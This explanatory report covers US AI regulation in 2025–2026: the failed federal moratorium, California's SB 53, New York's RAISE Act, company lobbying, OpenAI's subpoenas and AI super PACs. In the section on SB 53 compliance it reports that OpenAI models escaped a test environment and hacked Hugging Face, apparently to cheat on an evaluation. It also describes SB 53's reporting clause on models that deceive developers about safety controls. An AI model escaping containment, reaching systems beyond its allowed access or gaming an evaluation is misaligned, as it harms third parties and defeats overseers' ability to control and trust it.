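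Trade associations, including CCIA, TechNet and INCOMPAS (a telecommunications and internet group), backed preemption more directly. TechNet (2025) had told the White House that its members included many of the leading AI developers, and CCIA's members include Google and Meta. But membership is only weak evidence of what a particular company wanted.

The strongest evidence of direct lobbying is a June report in the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the effort, that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Of the three kinds of evidence, only this one connects Microsoft to the moratorium. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, publicly criticised it that month and argued that regulation could help the field advance. The Future of Life Institute found no public position on preemption from xAI.

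### Anthropic's opposition

Anthropic was the only one of the six companies to oppose the moratorium openly. Semafor reported in May that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against it, and on June 5 Amodei published an essay in the *New York Times*. He said he understood the worry about inconsistent state laws and competition with China, but called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". He argued that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so nobody could sensibly fix the rules for ten. He added that without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

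Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead of the ban. Developers of the most capable models would have to adopt policies for testing them, publish those policies and say what they had done about the risks before release. He noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did something like this voluntarily. He wanted a law because companies might stop disclosing this information as models became more powerful and commercial incentives changed.

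Anthropic published a fuller version on July 7. It would have applied only to large developers, with suggested cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It would also have made it illegal for a company to lie about whether it was following its own framework, so that existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who exposed the lie. Unlike SB 1047, the proposal contained no outside audits, ban on dangerous releases or duty of reasonable care. Anthropic already published its safety framework, so the proposal would have added little to its costs and more to those of developers that disclosed less.

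The Future of Life Institute summarised Amodei's position as a defence of the states' authority to set safety standards, but he also wrote in his June essay that state laws should stay narrowly focused on transparency and that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede them. He would therefore have accepted ceiling preemption in exchange for a modest binding rule. The institute treated Anthropic's later preference for federal rules over a "patchwork of state regulations" as a departure from its earlier stance, but Amodei had already taken that view in June. Anthropic differed from OpenAI and Google over what Congress should put in place before overriding the states.

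### The Senate's version and the 99–1 vote

Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Senators may strip out provisions that have no more than an incidental effect on the federal budget, and a plain ban on state laws could have been removed on those grounds. Cruz therefore made the moratorium a condition of $500 million in new funding under BEAD, a $42 billion federal programme to extend broadband. States that took a share would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the drafting would also put the existing $42 billion at risk, but Cruz's side denied this.

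Opposition came from both parties. In May, 40 state attorneys general had asked Congress to drop the provision, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. Josh Hawley, the Republican who had written the 2023 licensing framework with Blumenthal, promised to force a vote. The other pivotal Republican was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would shorten the pause to five years and let states keep laws on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

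That proviso could have undone the exemptions, because a company could have argued in court that almost any child-safety law covering its chatbot was an undue burden. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying that the text could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the moratorium.

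Cruz, who had written the Senate text and negotiated the compromise, was among the 99. The amendment to delete the moratorium needed only four Republican votes in addition to the 47 senators in the Democratic caucus, so the moratorium's supporters were likely to lose once Blackburn withdrew from the compromise. They had nothing to gain by voting for an unpopular provision, and Republican leaders were struggling to pass the rest of the bill, which passed later that day only with Vice President Vance's tie-breaking vote. The margin therefore shows that the moratorium had become a liability, but not how many of the 52 Republicans who voted to delete it objected to preemption itself. Goodwin's *Trump Administration Unveils Its AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a lasting split in the party between members who want lighter regulation and those who defend states' rights.

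The White House's Action Plan, published three weeks after the vote, suggested that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they distribute money, a weaker form of the funding condition. On August 21, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation. The next day, the law firm Mintz wrote in *Meta Platforms, Inc.'s AI Policies Under Investigation* (2025) that it saw no concrete indication that supporters of preemption would try again to advance legislation. They did try, in the annual defence bill, but Congress declined again, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026). Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws in December.

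### How strong is the patchwork argument?

The best argument for a single national rule is that a company trains one model, offers it in every state at once, and can't realistically train a separate version for California. If California delays a release or requires a change, it also affects people in Texas, who had no vote on it. States may also regulate the same thing slightly differently, with their own deadlines for reporting an incident, definitions of an incident, and attorneys general deciding what counts as reasonable care. OpenAI added that states can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones.

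Large companies already deal with differing state laws in other areas. Every state has its own law on notifying people of data breaches, and national firms usually design one process that meets the strictest of them. A developer could do something similar with transparency laws, because one well-written safety framework might satisfy several states. This works less well if states prescribe particular tests, and it fails if one state requires what another forbids. It also lets the strictest state set the national standard, which supports the point about Texas. The patchwork argument is therefore a serious reason for Congress to write a national rule, but a poor reason for the 2025 moratorium, which would have ended the differences between state rules by suspending most of them.

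Its supporters have relied heavily on bill counts:

| Source of the count | When | Bills introduced in 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 781 | not given |
| Mintz | August 2025 | 260, in 40 states | 22 |
| CCIA | November 2025 | 1,134 | 131 |

Mintz's figure is about a quarter of CCIA's. Mintz and CCIA evidently define an AI bill differently, because the three months between their counts can't explain the gap when most state legislatures finish their work by summer. On either count, roughly one bill in ten became law. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* traced the figure of nearly 800 that companies cited in March to a tracker run by MultiState, a consulting firm, and noted that not all of the bills placed requirements on the private sector. OpenAI cited its figure when it asked for relief from state rules on frontier model security,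 although no state had such a law in force at the time.

Trade groups also stress the cost of compliance. In October 2025 NetChoice (2025) called the burdens of a 50-state patchwork "impossible", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told the White House that the patchwork "disproportionately harms small businesses". The Chamber's objection applies to laws that regulate anyone who uses AI, since a small firm has fewer people to read them, but not to laws on frontier developers, which exempt small companies by design. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary in favour of preemption, valued the whole AI governance industry at $227 million. That figure excludes companies' own lawyers and engineers, but it is less than half of one percent of the $50 billion that PYMNTS reported Microsoft alone was investing in American AI infrastructure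 that year.

The largest figure came after the vote, in November 2025, when Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that about $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rested on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Wagener's reasoning was that preemption would speed up adoption, which would raise productivity and enlarge the economy, and the government would tax the additional output. Federal revenue is usually about 17 percent of GDP, so $561 billion implies roughly $3.3 trillion of additional output. If state laws slow adoption by only half as much as Wagener assumed, about half of that revenue would disappear.

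The estimate also depends on which state laws Congress overrides. Rules for employers, hospitals or insurers that use AI could plausibly slow its adoption, and most of any gain would come from overriding those rules. A law that makes a few developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents has little effect on whether a hospital buys their software. Even if Wagener's total were right, it would therefore give Congress little reason to override a law on frontier safety.

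## The transparency laws of California and New York, 2025–2026

While Congress debated the moratorium in 2025, legislators in California and New York were writing laws that it would have suspended. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. California's legislature passed SB 53 in September, and Newsom signed it within weeks. Each law lost some of the provisions that the industry most disliked along the way.

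### From the working group's report to SB 53

The experts whom Newsom appointed on the day he vetoed SB 1047 published a draft in March 2025 and a final report on June 17. In the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) declined to argue for or against any particular bill. Instead they set out principles, summed up as "trust but verify". They argued that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, so the state should make them disclose what they know and give outsiders ways to check it.

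Newsom had complained that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. The report defined evidence broadly because the science of testing AI models is still immature. Under this definition, policymakers could rely on modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries without waiting for a disaster. One of the report's historical cases was the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

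The group mainly recommended public information about safety practices and pre-release testing, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outsiders who test models, and a system for reporting incidents. It also recommended thresholds that officials could update. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, these recommendations mostly mirrored the bill Newsom had vetoed, except that the report barely discussed legal liability.

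Wiener had introduced SB 53 on January 7 as a much smaller bill to protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form. After the report came out, Wiener added the duties to publish and report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

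### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning it does itself. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers.

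The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

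The main duties are these:

- **Framework.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a document that describes how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, applies safeguards, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year.
- **Transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish basic facts with each new model, such as its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical report that most developers already publish with a model, is enough.
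- **Internal use.** Developers often use a model themselves for months before they release it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from such use.
- **Incidents.** A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.
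- **Honesty.** A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- **Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its directors every quarter.

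Each company, not the state, sets the content of its framework. If a company's framework says that outside experts must test its safeguards before it releases any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, releasing such a model without that testing breaks the law. A company that never made this promise would not break the law by doing the same. The first company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so in principle it could drop the promise, release the model and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

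The penalty for a large developer is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

### What the legislature took out

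Most of the weakening came in one set of amendments on September 5, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the changes. Among them, the legislature:

- deleted the audits;
- raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
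- withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors, who include many of the people who test models for dangerous abilities;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- let developers send summaries of internal-use risks to the state in confidence instead of publishing them;
- replaced the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered with yearly advice from the Department of Technology;
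- barred cities and counties from regulating the same risks.

The loss of the audit requirement matters most, because audits were the "verify" half of the working group's approach. A company's framework must still describe how it uses third parties, but the company does not have to use any. Enforcement therefore depends on what developers disclose and on employees who speak up. Altman and Amodei had both recommended independent audits to senators in 2023, and the requirement that the legislature cut would have given companies more than four years to prepare.

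Senator Scott Wiener's office usually presented SB 53, like SB 1047, as writing the developers' voluntary commitments into law. The description fits SB 53 better, though no company had promised the state a report on its internal use of models. The office also said SB 53 was the first law in the world to require developers to report a model that deceives them about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

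### What the companies said about SB 53

Anthropic endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the amendments. In the letter that the Assembly committee printed, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many of its competitors already followed. It argued that without a legal requirement, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It repeated that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but added that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

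SB 53 closely resembled the federal transparency standard that Anthropic had proposed in July, and neither required audits. Endorsing the bill therefore required few concessions from Anthropic, though the company did accept a 15-day deadline, confidential reports on internal use and fines for breaking its own promises. None of the other five companies endorsed the bill before it passed.

OpenAI took no public position on SB 53 by name before the legislature passed it. On August 11, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed a "parallel regulatory framework" or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency. One such framework is the EU's Code of Practice, which companies use to show that they meet the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose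 models. One such agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI.

Lehane argued that federal and international bodies, unlike states, can run tests that need classified information. He warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that many blame for the state's housing shortage. OpenAI (2025) published the request the next day, adding that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

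Critics answered the letter almost line by line. A company can sign the Code without obeying it, and California would have had no way to check. The agreement with CAISI is voluntary, so a company can leave it or ignore the testers' findings. Under the EU system, companies mostly disclose their safety documents to a regulator, whereas SB 53 makes them public. When Lehane wrote, the bill already exempted start-ups and other companies with less than $100 million in revenue from most of its duties. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the letter's appeal to federal leadership "very disingenuous", according to Transformer, because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. Lehane's March proposal to the White House supports Brundage's criticism, since it contained only voluntary measures.

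SB 53 requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents, neither of which requires a security clearance. Lehane's point about classified testing is sound, but the law does not require the state to test models.

The Decoder reported in October that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments about harmonising it with other standards. Kwon is right that Lehane did not ask for a veto in his letter. But if legislators had adopted the request as Lehane worded it, OpenAI could have satisfied the state with commitments it had already made, without publishing a framework or reporting an incident to California. In effect, Lehane asked for an exemption for OpenAI and any other developer that signed such commitments.

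The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least about as strict as California's. A developer may then follow that document if it declares that it is doing so, but failing to meet the document's requirements violates state law. This option covers only incident reports, and the EU Code does not qualify. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

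After the legislature passed the bill, Meta said the measure had areas for improvement but was a step in the right direction. The Future of Life Institute overlooked this comment when it reviewed company positions that autumn, and recorded no public stance from Meta. It found none from xAI either, although Musk had backed the stricter SB 1047. Google left the public argument to trade associations.

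### The trade associations' case

The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and several other groups opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet registered "oppose unless amended", a less hostile position than in 2024, when the California Chamber's coalition said no amendment could save SB 1047. In a joint letter, they thanked legislators for the recent changes and asked for more.

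The associations' best argument was that a small company can build a dangerous model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown, and that a revenue threshold would miss it. The working group had warned against thresholds of this kind for the same reason. SB 53 does place basic duties on smaller frontier developers, but these are weak because they carry no penalties. However, the industry had spent much of 2024 arguing that regulation would crush start-ups, and OpenAI made the same point in its August letter. A law that ignored revenue would cover more start-ups, so the associations and OpenAI were asking the legislature to move in opposite directions.

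The other objections are weaker:

- The associations complained that a $1 million fine was excessive for a "possible paperwork error". That sum is the maximum, and the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.
- They wanted more time than 15 days because a company may not know all the facts by then. The law lets developers amend a report later.
- They asked for a 60-day period in which companies could correct mistakes without penalty. Legislators refused. Such a period makes sense for a missing web page but not for a company that has already released a model in breach of its framework.
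- They feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the confidential summaries. The law limits who may read them and exempts them from public-records requests, but it can't guarantee that nobody will hack the office that stores them.

The California Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 on September 13 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on September 29 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework.

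### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode, which had three full-time employees and was one of the bill's three sponsors, also received a subpoena. Calvin made this public on October 10, after Newsom had signed the bill. He said he had waited because he did not want the dispute to distract from the bill's merits.

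The subpoenas came from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Encode had filed a brief that supported some of Musk's arguments. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about SB 53 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He accused the company of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and of implying that Musk was behind them. Encode refused to hand over any documents and said that Musk does not fund it. Calvin said OpenAI had not responded since.

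OpenAI also served a subpoena on Tyler Johnston at his home in Oklahoma. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had registered support for SB 53. He wrote that he would have happily answered a question about Musk's money, but that OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas.

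Kwon replied for OpenAI that Encode's support for Musk in court and its incomplete disclosure of its funders raised "legitimate questions", and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode. He said that subpoenas were a standard way to gather information in any lawsuit and that having a sheriff deliver them was standard procedure. He also posted an excerpt that he said showed every request made of Calvin.

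Some of this holds up. Musk runs a competitor, so it was reasonable to ask whether he paid for Encode's brief. The seven groups had also all criticized OpenAI, largely over the restructuring that the lawsuit was about, which makes it less likely that SB 53 was the reason for the whole campaign. But Kwon's own excerpt included the request about SB 53, and he didn't explain how a California transparency bill was relevant to Musk's claims. If the company only wanted to know who funded Encode, it could have asked for financial records.

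Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company in a personal capacity. He wrote that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He accepted that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but said there were many productive ways to engage with something like SB 53. Lehane had written on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill, and Calvin cited that post as one of his reasons for going public.

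Whatever OpenAI intended, a small organisation that receives a subpoena has to find a lawyer and spend staff time on the response, even if it hands over nothing, and lobbying reports do not show this burden.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored it. Leading the Future later campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Besides publishing a safety protocol and reporting incidents within 72 hours, they would have had to put appropriate safeguards in place, and they could not have released a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation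 and $30 million for later ones.

Both houses of the New York legislature had dropped the annual audit and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts of RAISE. The California committee's comparison of the two bills lists whistleblower protection in RAISE, but it cites an earlier version.

The industry fought the bill mainly through its associations. The Future of Life Institute lists Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA as groups through which Meta opposed it, and reports that a group with ties to Google argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. Microsoft also belongs to Tech:NYC. The AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded, includes universities as well as companies. In late 2025, when the bill awaited only the governor's decision, the AI Alliance ran online ads claiming that it would stifle job growth. The Verge estimated that the ads cost between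 $17,000 and $25,000.

Anthropic took no official position, but Jack Clark, its co-founder and head of policy, criticised the bill on X in June. He said some definitions were too broad or unclear for companies to know how to comply, and that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, endangering smaller companies. Gounardes replied that the bill did not apply to small companies. Its threshold of $100 million in computing costs did exclude nearly all of them, although a start-up with large investors and little revenue could have crossed it. Clark's concern about fines was better founded, because the bill set only a maximum and left the amount to the courts.

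Hochul had until the end of the year to act. MultiState (2025) suggested in October that if New York's law matched California's, both might stand up better to federal preemption. Matching laws also weaken the argument that state AI laws form a patchwork. In December, Hochul proposed replacing most of the bill with SB 53's language. The sponsors negotiated some of their own provisions back in, and she signed the bill that month, subject to chapter amendments that the legislature passed early in 2026.

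The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They replaced the computing-cost test with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, to oversee large developers and publish yearly reports. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

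| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing for one model | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Over $100 million of computing on frontier models | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue |
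| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No |
| Report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on critical risks | No | No |
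| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who oversees it | Attorney general and a new board | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because California can now fine a large developer that fails to publish a framework or follow it, even if no harm results.

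When Hochul signed the New York law, OpenAI and Anthropic both praised it and again asked for a federal one. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that transparency laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them. OpenAI's Lehane still preferred a single national standard but called the combination of New York and California a big step in the right direction. Four months earlier, he had asked California to accept OpenAI's existing commitments in place of its own rules. By December, California's legislature had passed SB 53 without that exemption and Hochul had narrowed RAISE to resemble it, so the New York law added little to what OpenAI already had to do. Clark's objections to fines and vague definitions were also much weaker by then.

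### Compliance with SB 53 since January 2026

SB 53's duties began on January 1, 2026. In December, Anthropic had published a "Frontier Compliance Framework" covering cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It kept this document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy it had followed since 2023. Other companies also have reason to keep two documents, because breaking a promise in the legal framework can lead to a fine, while breaking one in a voluntary policy usually harms only the company's reputation, unless the company has made misleading statements about it. Companies will therefore tend to put their more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy.

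The first public dispute concerned OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyber capability under its own safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards for models with this rating, in case they acted against their developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that these safeguards apply only if a model can also work autonomously over long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that the model had not shown this ability, citing "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has also said that it lacks a definitive test for long-range autonomy. Calvin replied on X that the company was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed them, and that the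 documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may be defensible, but the company wrote the framework, chose the tests it used in place of the missing one and judged the results. An outside auditor would have been well placed to settle the question. Only the attorney general can take it to court, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. The dispute also gives other developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since precise ones are easier to break.

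A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. It's not clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves more than 50 serious casualties or over $1 billion of damage. The remaining possibility is the clause on deception. It applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens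 in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A developer could dispute each part of that definition, and it is the first to judge whether the clause applies.

There is no public record of whether OpenAI or anyone else has filed an incident report with California. The state may share reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. On January 1, 2027, the day the RAISE Act takes effect, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries, which will not name the companies.

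## Lobbying budgets and the AI super PACs, from August 2025

The AI industry launched its first large election fund, Leading the Future, in August 2025, while New York's RAISE Act awaited Governor Hochul's signature. The fund had promises of more than $100 million, and its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor. Within a year Meta and Anthropic had also put tens of millions of dollars into politics, Meta to help candidates who favoured the industry and Anthropic to help a group that wanted more regulation. Spending on registered lobbying also grew but stayed much smaller. Anthropic gave one political non-profit about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

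### Federal lobbying since 2024

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about $24.3 million | $26.3 million | $19.0 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | about $14.8 million | $16.6 million | $9.4 million to June |
| Microsoft | about $10.3 million | $10.1 million | about $5.6 million to June |
| OpenAI | about $1.8 million | $3.0 million | $3.75 million |
| Anthropic | began in March | roughly $3 million | $5.6 million |
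| X, which xAI bought in 2025 | $0.72 million | $0.72 million | $0.38 million to June |

Most of the 2025 figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a non-profit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The 2024 figures are calculated from the year-on-year changes in the same analysis. For 2026, the OpenAI and Anthropic totals combine half-year figures from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, with third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 total is an estimate. Its spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, so it spent a little over $1.2 million in the first half of 2025. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending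 exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put its spending in the last quarter of 2025 at $1.1 million. These totals exclude lobbying in Sacramento and Albany.

Meta spends the most on lobbying by a wide margin. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that it did so again in the third quarter of 2026, with $5.9 million. Meta's budget has grown slowly, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which started from almost nothing, had each spent more by September 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic employs far fewer lobbyists than Google or Meta, but it has outspent OpenAI in every quarter since the end of 2025.

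Published lobbying totals for Google and Microsoft vary by source. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gave Alphabet $5.3 million, while Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gave Google $3.57 million. For 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* put Alphabet at $13.1 million and Microsoft at $9.36 million, both lower than Issue One's figures. The most likely reason is that Issue One added reports from outside lobbying firms or subsidiaries. In a count of OpenAI's spending for 2023 to 2025 by Ithildin, an independent dossier, adding three outside firms raised the total from about $5 million, based on OpenAI's own reports, to $6.95 million. A company's own report should normally include what it pays such firms, so the higher figure may count some money twice.

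The same problem probably explains a total that many newspapers repeated in October 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae blamed the gap on accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law. But different definitions can't explain why the three published numbers add up to less than POGO's total. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same definition, so their figures can be compared fairly.

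The forms show little about what the companies wanted. Anthropic's third-quarter report listed the AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls on chips, Trump's executive order renaming AI "superintelligence", and a bill to make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. OpenAI reported lobbying on cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share safety information. Meta's lobbyists covered child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy. Issue One says that Meta privately tried to insert immunity from child-safety lawsuits into the Kids Online Safety Act, but Meta's report shows only that it lobbied on the subject.

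The size of a company's lobbying budget is therefore weak evidence of whether it supports regulation. Anthropic was one of the fastest-growing spenders, and it had endorsed SB 53 and opposed the 2025 moratorium, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to lobby, including a public quarrel with the Trump administration, so its total can't count as money spent for safety rules.

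### Leading the Future and the crypto model

Leading the Future borrowed its plan from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises the plan in three parts: raise a very large sum, spend some of it to punish candidates who favour strict rules, and spread the rest among allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. The advertisements did not mention crypto, and she lost the primary. Her loss could serve as a warning to other members of Congress, and such a threat works best if the group rarely has to carry it out.

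Leading the Future also shares people with Fairshake. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, had been a spokesman for Fairshake and earlier worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. The other, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican who co-founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory. The Wall Street Journal reported that the launch followed talks between Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who had helped set up Fairshake.

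The network has four main parts:

- **Leading the Future** is the central super PAC, which collects most of the money.
- **Think Big** is a super PAC that spends on Democratic candidates.
- **American Mission** is a super PAC that spends on Republican candidates.
- **Build American AI** is a 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns.

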